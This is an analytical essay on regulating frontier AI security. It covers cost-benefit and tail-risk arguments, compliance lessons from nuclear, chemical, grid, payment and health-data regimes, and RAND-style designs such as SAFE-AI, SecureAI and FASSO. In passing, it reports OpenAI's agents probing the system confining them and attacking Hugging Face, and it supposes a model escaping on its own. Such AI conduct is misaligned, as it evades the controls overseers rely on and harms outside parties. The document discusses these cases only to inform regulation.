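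Gan does not convert risk into money, but the break-even test can. Removing 67 percentage points of risk is worth giving up 13 per cent of the services' value if a catastrophe would cost more than about a fifth of that value, which almost any catastrophe would. The sacrifice looks worthwhile largely because the starting risk is so high. If the original risk were 0.75 per cent and the policy removed the same share of it, the catastrophe would have to cost about 19 times the value of the services.

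The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the inputs as the group's judgements, not measurements. The model deals with loss of control, so it doesn't estimate the cost of protecting weights from thieves. For a security rule, it mainly shows that the answer depends on how well the safety work performs. Gan notes that nobody has measured this, which is also a difficulty for a legislator choosing r.

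The harm from losing ground to foreign rivals is especially hard to judge. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. If a rule slowed American development by 10 per cent while a rival kept its pace, a six-month lead would last five years. Mitch and colleagues mention Chinese developers in particular, who may not face similarly strict standards.

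But if security is weak, a single theft could erase the same lead. Strict protection of the weights might therefore help the United States stay ahead, and this part of C could even be negative. This argument supports measures that stop spies much more strongly than measures that delay the release of a finished model. It would also be weaker if a rival could catch up mainly through its own research or open models.

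### Losses too large for an average

The test multiplies a probability by a loss, which can mislead when the loss is very large. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known version of this argument, about climate change, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He starts from the fact that people can learn little from experience about events far outside it. Once an analysis allows for this ignorance, the probability of extreme events falls only slowly as they get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

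The expected loss depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion, which gives an expected loss of $10 billion. If each tenfold increase in the loss makes it twenty times less likely, the larger losses add $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, and the total approaches $20 billion. If each tenfold increase makes it only five times less likely, they add $20 billion, $40 billion, $80 billion and so on. The total then grows without limit, so the answer depends on the largest loss the analyst includes.

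People can't lose more than everything they have. But Weitzman's result, which economists call the Dismal Theorem, also relies on each dollar mattering more as people become poorer, so the harm to their welfare can grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero. To get a finite answer, Weitzman has to put a value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing a single death. The policy advice then depends heavily on that value, and nobody has good evidence for what it should be.

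Weitzman drew on 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide to show that such disasters are not absurdly remote. He suggested that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there was about a 5 per cent chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain". AI has no comparable set of physical studies, so his point about ignorance applies at least as strongly there. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

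Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on very special assumptions. If society could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion, Weitzman's assumptions about welfare imply that it should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. No real society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should. Nordhaus suggests treating the end of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

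He also shows that fat tails alone are not enough. In a simplified version of the model, α measures how strongly people dislike risk, and the probability of a very low level of consumption c is roughly proportional to c to the power of k. A smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected welfare is finite as long as:

α < k + 2

The calculation works normally with α at 2.5 and k at 1.5, but it breaks down with α at 3.5 and k at 1. The first sequence of losses above also shows that a fat tail need not break the calculation, because its tail is fat by Weitzman's definition and its total is still finite. Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption and did not find a tail fat enough for the theorem to apply, though history may be a poor guide to a new technology.

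Nordhaus's other objection matters more for security rules. The original theorem does not include policy, so it shows at most that the danger is enormous. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice between policies. A rule that stopped criminals from stealing weights might prevent a $1 trillion cyberattack but do nothing about a far more capable system that escaped on its own. For the second disaster, r would be zero, so a larger L would make no difference.

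Strict security might also slightly raise the chance of extinction, by slowing safety research or pushing development towards a less careful country. If any tiny chance of extinction could justify a rule, the same reasoning could justify rejecting it. The argument from tail risk is therefore a weak reason to support a particular bill unless somebody can explain how that bill makes the worst outcome less likely.

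Nordhaus uses building codes to show how to check how much the tail matters. Planners might first decide how far houses should stand from a fault by preparing for an earthquake with a 1 per cent yearly chance, then repeat the analysis for rarer earthquakes. If the distance stays at about 100 metres, they can safely leave out the rarer events. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no stable answer. A legislator could do the same with AI by adding larger disasters one at a time, each with its own p and r, and checking whether the best rule changes.

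### Precaution without a probability

Another response to the uncertainty is to regulate without a precise p. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' international duties to regulate AI, applies the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" of the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It argues that, under this principle, the worst case for AI is bad enough to justify regulation without conclusive evidence of the threat.

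This is fairly persuasive against a demand for proof, since people buy smoke alarms without conclusive evidence of a fire. But the principle doesn't determine how strict the rule should be, and Sunstein still considers cost relevant. On climate change, he says governments should choose the methods that reduce the risk at the lowest cost.

In the example, his condition favours starting with the tiered rule, which costs $125 million for each percentage point of risk it removes, compared with $250 million for the strict rule. It doesn't determine whether to go on to the strict rule, which would remove 12 more points at about $333 million each. Deciding that requires at least a rough view of p and L.

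Some European authorities give precaution more weight. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the European Commission has said that judging whether a precaution is proportionate "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". That is sensible if it means officials should consider harms that are hard to price. It would be less helpful as a reason to ignore costs, because a rule's side effects can include serious harms of this kind too.

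### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The basic test also assumes that nobody learns anything from one year to the next. Suppose the undecided person could find out whether the sceptic or the worried person was right. They would have a 30 per cent chance of adopting the strict rule and gaining $5 billion a year, and a 70 per cent chance of adopting no rule and losing nothing. The average gain would be $1.5 billion a year, compared with $0.26 billion from the tiered rule today. The information would therefore be worth about $1.2 billion a year, so a rule that did little more than produce good evidence could pay for itself.

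Waiting for evidence is risky when the harm is permanent. A company can relax its security if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't recover weights that someone has copied. This is a good reason to protect the weights earlier than the yearly calculation suggests, since a model stolen this year could also do harm in later years.

Regulation can be hard to reverse too. A new agency will have staff who want to keep it, and large companies may defend a rule that keeps out competitors. A lost technological lead may not come back. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prefer measures that are quick to undo if they prove unnecessary, such as extra monitoring, over measures that permanently change who may build AI.

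### What economic models find

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show how much irreversible harm can matter. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses when to switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. Society doesn't know whether the technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. A planner who wants the best result for society adopts the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it would do the least damage, and becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster.

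In the numerical example, the chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster starts at 20 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in an AI Impacts survey, to include lesser harms as well. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the initial risk is about 1 per cent a year. Damage in each affected sector would be between one and five times what the sector produces, and half of the sectors using the technology could not stop using it.

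After 20 quiet years, the planner's estimate falls from 20 per cent to about 8, and after 40 years to about 3. The planner takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The more useful technology spreads more slowly because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes future output more important relative to today's, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little output. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

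Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax matched to each sector's external cost would correct this. If the government can't set separate taxes, it can help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it seems safe.

This model supports caution, but its conclusions depend on some large assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would be a reason to experiment. They also assume that nobody can prevent misuse, and say that faster adoption could become the best policy if regulation did prevent it. That is a significant argument for security rules, because good protection could let society use AI sooner.

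*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse the risks of frontier AI, points out that a planner in this model must already have some idea of how large the damage would be. It also considers what would happen if a regulator dramatically overestimated the probability or severity of a disaster. In the example with the two rules, a legislator who thought p was 5 per cent when it was really 0.1 per cent would choose the strict rule and waste $4.8 billion a year. A legislator who made the opposite mistake would give up a gain of $5 billion a year. The two errors cost about the same here, so neither optimism nor pessimism is obviously safer.

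*Both eyes open* (2023) also finds that beliefs matter. It models regulatory markets, in which companies buy oversight from competing private regulators, and finds that the need for them depends on how risky AI is and how much speed a company gains by skipping safety measures. The case for oversight also changes when the model includes harm that companies don't expect to pay for.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) focuses on disagreement between companies and the government. Its model assumes that a developer is more optimistic about its product than the regulator is. Making the developer pay for actual damage then works poorly, because the developer expects to pay very little. A tax set in advance could work if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but the tax would be higher for optimists, so developers would pretend to be pessimistic.

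The best policy in the model has two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, it limits the product to a small group of users, studies the results, and then either approves it or withdraws it. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, and the policy still works if the developer could not afford to pay for a disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the policy to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, which the law did not require.

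The benefit of testing disappears if a release can't be undone. In that case, the best policy in the model is to allow only products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm, which is essentially the break-even test. A limited release could also be irreversible if one of the first users stole the AI model.

The model evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs, so it can't show that the regulator is right and the developer wrong. It also assumes that the regulator will interpret test results well and act in the public interest, which people who distrust the government would dispute. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and its conclusion has changed considerably since the 2023 version, in which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough and favoured combining testing with liability. Because the economists' recommendations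 changed so much with their assumptions, legislators should be wary of basing rules directly on either model.

Testing before approval is still useful for security, although a trial with ordinary customers provides little evidence about whether spies could steal the weights. A closer equivalent would be to let a skilled team try to steal a dummy file from the company's servers before the company trained a more dangerous model. If the team succeeded, the company could repair its defences before it had anything valuable to lose, and the regulator would have a much better estimate of r.

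## What security rules in other industries show

An AI security rule's effect on risk depends partly on whether companies obey it, and other industries have decades of experience with compliance. Mitch and colleagues describe eight American regulatory regimes that protect dangerous sites or sensitive data. These cases help test whether fear of catastrophe has led to government-led rules and whether those rules worked.

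### Who took charge, and why

The table gives the reason for each regime, who leads it, and the main weakness that Mitch and colleagues report.

| What the regime protects | Main reason for it | Who leads | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Fear of a radioactive release | Government | None described |
| Chemical facilities | Fear of theft or sabotage | Government | Outdated cyber guidance; legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
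| Electricity grid | Repeated blackouts | Industry, with government approval and enforcement | Gaps in the standards |
| Payment card data | Widespread fraud | Industry | Scanners that missed known flaws |
| Health records | Patients' privacy as records became digital | Government | Too few audits and investigators |
| Classified information held by contractors | Government secrets | Government | Heavy burden on small firms |
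| Other defence information held by contractors | Government data | Government | Unreliable self-attestation |
| Cloud services for federal agencies | Government data | Government | Slow authorisation |

The government took charge in nuclear power and chemicals, the two industries where the main reason for security rules was fear of a catastrophe, which fits RAND's claim. But it also took charge in four other industries to protect data, so government control is poor evidence that anyone feared a disaster.

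The power grid fits less well. In 1965 a failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The government's investigators recommended voluntary measures, and the industry regulated itself for decades. So even an actual, very large failure didn't lead directly to government control.

Eight cases can't settle the question, especially since Mitch and colleagues chose them partly to show different kinds of leadership. They also looked only at industries that ended up with a regime, so their list would omit any industry where people feared a disaster but no rule followed.

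A wider search might show a different pattern. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) looked across all federal agencies for cases that could inform AI regulation. Its cases include the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Reserve and the office that regulates commercial space launches, none of which the RAND team studied.

### Reactors and chemical plants

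A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a nuclear plant, and the commission can change, suspend or revoke it if the company breaks the rules. Operators report performance figures and any event that could compromise security. The commission then directs its inspections at plants with repeated or serious problems and publishes its penalties online.

The licence gives the commission a lot of power, because an operator can't run its plant without it. By contrast, a contractor that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can stop doing that work and sell to other customers.

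Mitch and colleagues describe no failing in the nuclear regime, but they give no measure of how well plants would withstand an attack. Private companies could not own reactors before the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so licensing came as a condition of entering a new industry. AI developers, by contrast, already have products and customers, and would probably resist licensing much harder.

More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards gave companies more freedom in how they secured their sites. The rules covered sites that held more than a set quantity of certain chemicals. Each site had to meet 18 standards based on outcomes, such as deterring theft and securing its computer systems. It assessed its own weaknesses and wrote a security plan, which officials from the Department of Homeland Security reviewed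 and helped to improve.

The fear of catastrophe that created this regime was not enough to maintain it. According to Mitch and colleagues, congressional auditors found in 2020 that the department had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some sites thought the standards no longer applied to them. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and the government could no longer enforce the standards, even though the chemicals had not become any safer.

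### The grid and payment cards

The power grid's standards, set by the industry body NERC, were still voluntary when the grid suffered its largest blackout in 2003. Congress made them binding two years later.

This is a warning about voluntary standards, since the industry had almost 40 years to make them work. It is weaker evidence that binding standards work well, because Mitch and colleagues do not compare blackouts before and after the change. They also cite a 2019 review by congressional auditors, which found that the grid's cybersecurity standards, though legally binding, still left out some of what a leading standards organisation recommends.

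The payment card industry has kept control of its own rules. Its council sets 12 requirements for the shops, banks and processors that handle card data, and automated network scans are part of how companies show that they comply. In 2020 the computer scientists Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested these scanners. According to Mitch and colleagues, some did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses could still get a certificate. A government agency that relied on the same scanners would have had the same problem.

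Both industries had a selfish reason to regulate themselves. A power company that neglects its equipment can cause a blackout for its neighbours, and fraud at one shop can cost other businesses money. AI developers have less reason to police each other, because someone who steals a model from one of them will mostly harm outsiders. They do have some shared interest, since one laboratory's disaster could turn the public against all of them, but this pressure is weaker and slower than the threat of a spreading blackout.

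Mitch and colleagues say that even these two regimes depend on powers that the government granted. That is true of the grid but doubtful for payment cards, since they cite no law behind the card standard in their own comparison. A shop that wants to take cards has to deal with the card networks, which can insist on good security without the state's help. AI developers have no obvious equivalent gatekeeper. Their suppliers of chips and cloud computing come closest, but some of them also develop frontier AI or have invested in companies that do.

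### What happened when auditors checked

The best evidence from these industries is about checking compliance. In the early years of HIPAA, the law that protects American health records, officials mostly relied on organisations to assess themselves. In 2016 and 2017, the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audited 207 of them. Many had made little effort to comply or could not show that they had seriously tried, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024).

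The audits were also weak. They examined at most eight of the 180 requirements in the office's own audit guide, and none of the eight concerned the physical and technical safeguards that keep intruders out. The office found serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened only three follow-up reviews. It then did no more audits for years, and told Congress it lacked the money.

The civil rights office replied that the audits were voluntary and meant to help, and that it could not force anyone to make repairs because the law lets an organisation pay a fine instead. The HHS Office of Inspector General disagreed, pointing out that an organisation that has paid a fine must still obey the law. But if nobody checks again, an organisation can easily pay the fine and change nothing. For a danger as serious as stolen model weights, the power to order repairs may matter more than the size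 of the fine.

Mitch and colleagues report that the number of health-record investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. Breaches affecting 500 or more people rose by 87 per cent between 2016 and 2022, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Weak enforcement may have contributed to the increase, but ransomware gangs also became more active over the same period, so the figures don't show how many breaches better audits would have prevented.

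Defence contractors did little better when the Department of Defense initially let them attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they were not consistently using the required protections, including multifactor login, which even SL1 requires. These companies held information that foreign spies would want. Some may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied about following them, but the data was equally exposed either way. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before winning a contract.

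Organisations do not always follow rules that require independent checks, as federal agencies' use of cloud services shows. Under FedRAMP, outside assessors examine a cloud service before federal agencies may use it. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the congressional audit office, found that nine agencies were using services without FedRAMP authorisation. The nine included the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

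GAO treats slow authorisation and agencies' use of unapproved services as separate problems, although Mitch and colleagues cite this report as evidence that the first caused the second. Agencies told GAO that they used unapproved services because they had special needs or had started using a service before FedRAMP existed. GAO also blamed the White House budget office for not monitoring agencies properly. This matters because faster approvals would not stop an agency from ignoring the rules if nobody was checking.

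Approval was also expensive. Eight cloud companies gave GAO estimates from $300,000 to $3.7 million, though they counted different costs. Two companies complained that assessors interpreted the same requirements inconsistently. In an earlier review, almost half of 24 agencies told GAO that the programme had improved the security of their data, which is mildly encouraging but is only the agencies' own opinion.

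These cases fairly strongly support independent checking, whoever leads the regime. Regulators in most of the eight industries rarely punish anyone. They usually give a company a list of repairs and a deadline, which is sensible as long as they have enough staff to check that the repairs were made. The health regime had the government's legal authority but lacked the staff to use it well.

The evidence from other industries is mostly about whether organisations followed the rules, and a company can follow every rule and still have its data stolen by a skilled hacker. The RAND team could not rank the regimes by the security they achieved, but it expects a government-enforced regime for AI to provide high security and an industry-led one to provide medium to low security. This is a reasonable guess, since the government can compel every company to take part, but the case studies don't establish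 it.

### A fence around a university

Regulators also have to decide how much detail to put in a rule. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. A prescriptive standard might require a fence around the site, which would be expensive and do little to stop a thief who was a student or could pass for one. Locks and identity checks at the building itself would probably work better.

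An outcome-based standard would only require the university to keep unauthorised people away from the chemicals, so the university could choose its own locks. But compliance would be harder to inspect, because two inspectors might disagree about whether the locks and identity checks are good enough, whereas anyone can see whether a fence is there. The university would also have to study its own weaknesses and write a convincing plan, which small health care providers have struggled to do under HIPAA because they lack the expertise.

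The people RAND interviewed disagreed about which approach is better. One security manager said the precise rules for classified information were easier to understand and follow. Others found prescriptive rules too rigid, and a security expert warned that companies may complete the required steps and assume they are secure.

AI companies would face the same trade-off. Suppose a rule capped outgoing data at one megabyte per second, so that stealing a one-terabyte model took more than 11 days. An inspector could check this easily. But if a developer fit similar capabilities into a 50-gigabyte model, a thief could copy it in about 14 hours without exceeding the limit. A rule that required the company to keep criminal gangs from copying the weights would still make sense for the smaller model, but an inspector would need to know a lot about such gangs to check compliance.

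It therefore seems best for regulators to prescribe basic measures for every company, such as multifactor login, and to set required outcomes where the technology changes quickly. Several existing regimes mix both approaches, as do the government-led designs that Mitch and colleagues propose for AI. But outcome-based standards only work if the regulator has the skill to judge a company's plan and the time to test it. A regulator without enough staff might do better with a short list of precise rules, even if some of them fit badly.

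### How far this applies to AI companies

It should be much easier to find enough inspectors for AI than for health care. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, so the 207 audits reached about one in 5,000. If there were ten frontier developers, the same number of audits would allow about 20 visits to each. Most of these developers can also afford their own security teams. Compliance burdens have kept some small companies out of defence work, but that is a weaker objection to rules for the largest laboratories.

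Finding inspectors with the right skills would be harder. They would need to understand both AI systems and the methods of foreign spies, and AI companies could probably pay such people far more than the government can. A regulator with only a few companies to watch might also become too close to them, or depend on them to explain the technology.

AI also changes much faster than the industries in the RAND study. Ten-year-old cybersecurity guidance is a problem for a chemical plant and would be nearly useless to a frontier AI developer. This strengthens the case for the grid's approach, in which industry engineers help write the standards and a public body enforces them.

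The attackers differ too. Shops and clinics mainly face criminals, and scanning for known flaws is a reasonable defence against many of them. It would do much less against a foreign intelligence service that had found a flaw nobody else knew about. Defence contractors are a closer comparison because states want what they hold. Their record is discouraging, since some had not taken even basic precautions.

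None of the eight regimes had to guard something that might try to escape by itself. In 2026, OpenAI's agents in effect looked for weaknesses in the system confining them. Existing rules for inspections and repairs could still help with this danger, but the standards would have to be new because the older ones were written for threats from people.

Regulators in older industries could also learn from visible failures. Millions of people noticed the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, and health care organisations have to report breaches of patients' records. The theft of a model's weights might stay secret, so an AI regulator that waited for a failure as obvious as a blackout before tightening a weak rule could easily wait too long.

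## Four ways to regulate AI security, from strictest to lightest

Mitch and colleagues used their study of other industries to develop four designs for securing frontier AI. Three are hypothetical regimes they named SAFE-AI, SecureAI and the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). The fourth has no binding rules.

| Design | Who leads | Coverage | Requirements | Checks | After a breach |
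|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | A Commerce Department regulator, under a new law | Developers of general-purpose models, in tiers | Basic measures for all; protection against state attackers for the top tier | Government inspections and test attacks | Repair plan, then fines, suspension or publicity |
| SecureAI | The federal office that runs FedRAMP | Developers whose models federal agencies use | SL1 to SL5, depending on the data | Accredited private assessors | Repair plan, then loss of authorisation |
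| FASSO | An industry consortium | Developers that choose to join | Standards that members help to write | Accredited private auditors | Repair plan, then loss of certificate and publicity |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Companies that want help | None | None | No penalty |

### A law for all developers

SAFE-AI would need an act of Congress. The law would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates models by voluntary agreement, into a regulator that could set requirements, inspect companies and punish them. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate approval, to oversee major decisions. Developers would report how much computing power they used to train their models, and this rough measure of danger would determine their tier.

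| Tier | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Over 10^26 FLOP | A plan to withstand state attackers, regular audits, government test attacks, continuous reporting |
| Medium risk | 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | A plan to meet the basic measures, yearly audits |
| Low risk | Under 10^23 FLOP | Registration, the basic measures, self-certification |

Mitch and colleagues suggest setting the basic measures at about SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. This seems excessive for the bottom tier, whose models take less than a thousandth of the computing power that would put them in the top tier. Few criminals would spend $1 million to steal such a model. The bottom tier also has no lower limit, so a university group might have to register every small model it trained unless the Commerce Department exempted it. Companies in this tier would certify their own compliance,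 which worked badly among defence contractors.

Top-tier companies would also have to achieve an outcome, such as keeping sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering the weights. Each company would study its own weaknesses and write a security plan, and government inspectors would check whether it followed the plan. Hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could also run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in.

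Laboratories in all three tiers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. A quick report could help the government warn other laboratories. But the deadline wouldn't help with a theft that nobody noticed, so the penetration tests are probably more useful against spies.

SAFE-AI also aims to prevent misuse, but its standards are based on security levels for protecting model weights from theft, so a company could meet them and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak.

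### How much the fines would deter

A company that failed an inspection would first get time to fix the problem, perhaps 90 days for a moderate failure and 30 for a critical one. A thief limited to one megabyte per second could copy about 2.6 terabytes in 30 days, so the regulator would need to require protection until the problem is fixed.

If the company missed its deadline, it would face fines. They would start at $100,000 for lapses such as late reporting and rise to $10 million for repeated failure to use core protections. For critical violations, such as wilful negligence, they would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem. To avoid ruining smaller firms, Mitch and colleagues would cap the total at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent.

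For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the cap would be $400 million. After the first $10 million, daily fines of $5 million would reach the cap in (400 − 10)/5, or 78 days. The company would then pay no further fines for leaving the flaw in place.

In the earlier example, where a breach would cost others $500 billion, the best level of security for society cost about $905 million more than the level the company would choose. A company that cared only about profit would rather pay a single $400 million fine, though it might reconsider if the regulator could charge the maximum every year. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the daily penalty would have no effect, because the $10 million starting fine already equals the cap of 2 per cent of revenue.

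European data protection law allows higher fines. According to Mitch and colleagues, regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater. That rule would double the larger company's maximum fine to $800 million.

Suspension would be a much stronger deterrent. For repeated or severe violations, SAFE-AI's regulator could stop a company from training or deploying frontier models until it fixed the flaw. The $20 billion company would lose about $385 million each week it could not sell its services, almost as much as the maximum fine. But a board appointed by the president would protect less against abuse of this power than a court would.

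### Conditions for federal contracts

SecureAI would use the government's power as a customer. The White House budget office could start it with a policy memo, and officials would then add a clause to federal purchasing rules, all without waiting for Congress. A developer that wanted federal business would write a security plan and hire an accredited assessor to test its defences. Authorisation would last for a set period, such as two years, and the FedRAMP office could suspend or revoke it if the developer failed to fix a weakness.

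The required protection depends on how agencies would use the model. A model that handled personal or financial records would need SL1 to SL3, and one that handled law enforcement or critical infrastructure data would need SL4. A model that analysed secret intelligence or informed military decisions would need SL5.

SAFE-AI's standards, by contrast, aim only at SL3 to SL4. SAFE-AI has the strictest legal form but not the strictest standard, even though Mitch and colleagues say it would set the highest security bar. They also argue that an opt-in regime can't be too demanding, or developers would stop seeking government work. That argument is hard to reconcile with asking for SL5.

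Part of the explanation is that a customer can reasonably ask more of one supplier than a legislature can ask of a whole industry, and that SAFE-AI would raise security at companies that never sell to the government. But SL4 is meant to stop only the standard operations of state hackers. If a legislator wants a statute because the most capable states might make a frontier model their top target, SL4 is one level too low.

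Writing SL5 into the law today would not solve this, because some of the technology it requires doesn't exist yet. SecureAI has the same problem. Its top level would probably either keep every frontier model out of secret work or lead agencies to make exceptions, much as some agencies used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised.

The penalty also depends on how much a company values federal business. If government contracts brought in 2 per cent of the $20 billion company's revenue, losing them for a year would cost it as much as SAFE-AI's maximum fine, while a laboratory with no federal customers would lose nothing.

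### An industry certificate

FASSO would be a consortium of AI developers and security experts. Government representatives could attend but not vote. One committee would write the standards, another would decide who deserved a certificate, and a third would accredit the auditors. A neutral panel would settle disputes. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. If a member failed to fix a weakness, the consortium could withdraw its certificate and publish a summary of the violation.

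People who run AI systems may know which measures give the most protection for the money. Mitch and colleagues also expect companies to take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. Under government rules, companies might do no more than complete a checklist.

FASSO's obvious weakness is that a careless company can choose not to join. Publishing violations would give members a reason to follow the rules but would also make joining less attractive. FASSO therefore suits an industry in which most companies want to be careful and need some assurance that their rivals will be too. It would do little about a single company that has a dangerous model and is determined to stay out.

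### Help without rules

Under the fourth design, the government would offer help that companies cannot easily buy, such as intelligence. An industry expert told the RAND team that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can already get, and too little analysis that would help executives make decisions. A laboratory deciding between SL3 and SL4 would benefit more from knowing whether a foreign state was targeting it than from a list of suspicious internet addresses. The government could name one agency as the main contact, give some company employees security clearances, or write summaries that leave out secret sources.

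Government penetration testers can imitate foreign spies because they have access to classified reports about them. They can also spend longer on a test. One CISA team spent eight months on a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. But companies may hesitate to show the government their weaknesses because that could lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the testers and the company's defenders work together openly.

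The third kind of help is staff vetting. A laboratory could submit the names of applicants for sensitive jobs, and a federal agency would check them against security databases and return a pass or fail. A similar programme for chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such checks can flag innocent people and may miss an employee with a clean record who is careless or wants money. Full security clearances would exclude foreign citizens, on whom AI research relies heavily.

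The government may not have enough people to provide all this. Cuts in early 2025 reduced CISA's team of testers, and the agency that investigates applicants for clearances already had a large backlog.

Voluntary cooperation would be a weak substitute for rules at a company that doesn't want to be secure, but it could work alongside any of the other designs. Strict rules make it more necessary, because a company that must keep out foreign spies will need intelligence about them and help vetting its staff.

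### RAND's ratings

Mitch and colleagues rate the designs on three questions. The ratings are their own judgements, and nobody has tried any of the designs on AI companies.

| Design | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
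| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

The compliance ratings combine how many companies a regime covers with how many would obey it. SAFE-AI is rated high partly because it covers every company, but it would deserve that rating only if it avoided the shortage of inspectors that weakened the health privacy rules.

The ratings of FASSO's burden also conflict. In the summary comparison, Mitch and colleagues rate it the same as that of voluntary cooperation, which places no burden on anyone. In a more detailed comparison later in the study, they call it "moderate", the same as SecureAI's.

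Both descriptions could be accurate, because FASSO imposes real duties only on companies that join. But a light burden is a large part of the case for FASSO, and encrypting the weights and isolating networks cost about the same whoever wrote the standard. If the burden were light, the most likely reasons would be that FASSO's standards were weak or that few companies had joined.

### Private certifiers with a government licence

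Other proposals fall between SAFE-AI and FASSO. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private certifiers, which would compete for customers. A developer could choose a certifier, meet its safety and security standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for damages.

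Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't have to compensate people for frauds that callers commit. Competition would let certifiers try different methods, such as having AI run the inspections. The protection would not apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have been sued over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

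A certifier's standards would determine whether the exchange improved security. In the earlier example, a company that could pay at most $50 billion in damages would spend about $322 million on security. This spending and its expected losses would total about $653 million.

If a certificate removed the liability, the company would gain by joining even if the certifier made it spend up to about $637 million on security. Spending that much would halve the chance of a breach, from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent. But a lenient certifier might require only the $90 million that the company would spend without liability, and the chance would rise to 2 per cent. Certification could therefore make the public either safer or less safe than liability alone.

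Companies that can choose their certifier have a reason to pick a lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes competing certifiers for frontier AI and recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. Insurers would lose money if they misjudged a developer's risks, so they would have a better incentive than certifiers to assess those risks accurately, provided that they could put a price on them.

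Ball anticipates the problem by proposing that the government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. A careful company could then lose its protection because of another customer's violations, so it would want to avoid a lax certifier. But the threat may be hard to carry out. If most leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might look for reasons not to do it.

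The plan also works only if companies fear lawsuits. In Hyperdimensional's *putting private governance into action*, Ball calls it "all upside" for developers, who could leave at any time and return to ordinary liability. So a certifier can't ask for more than the protection is worth to a company, which is never more than its assets.

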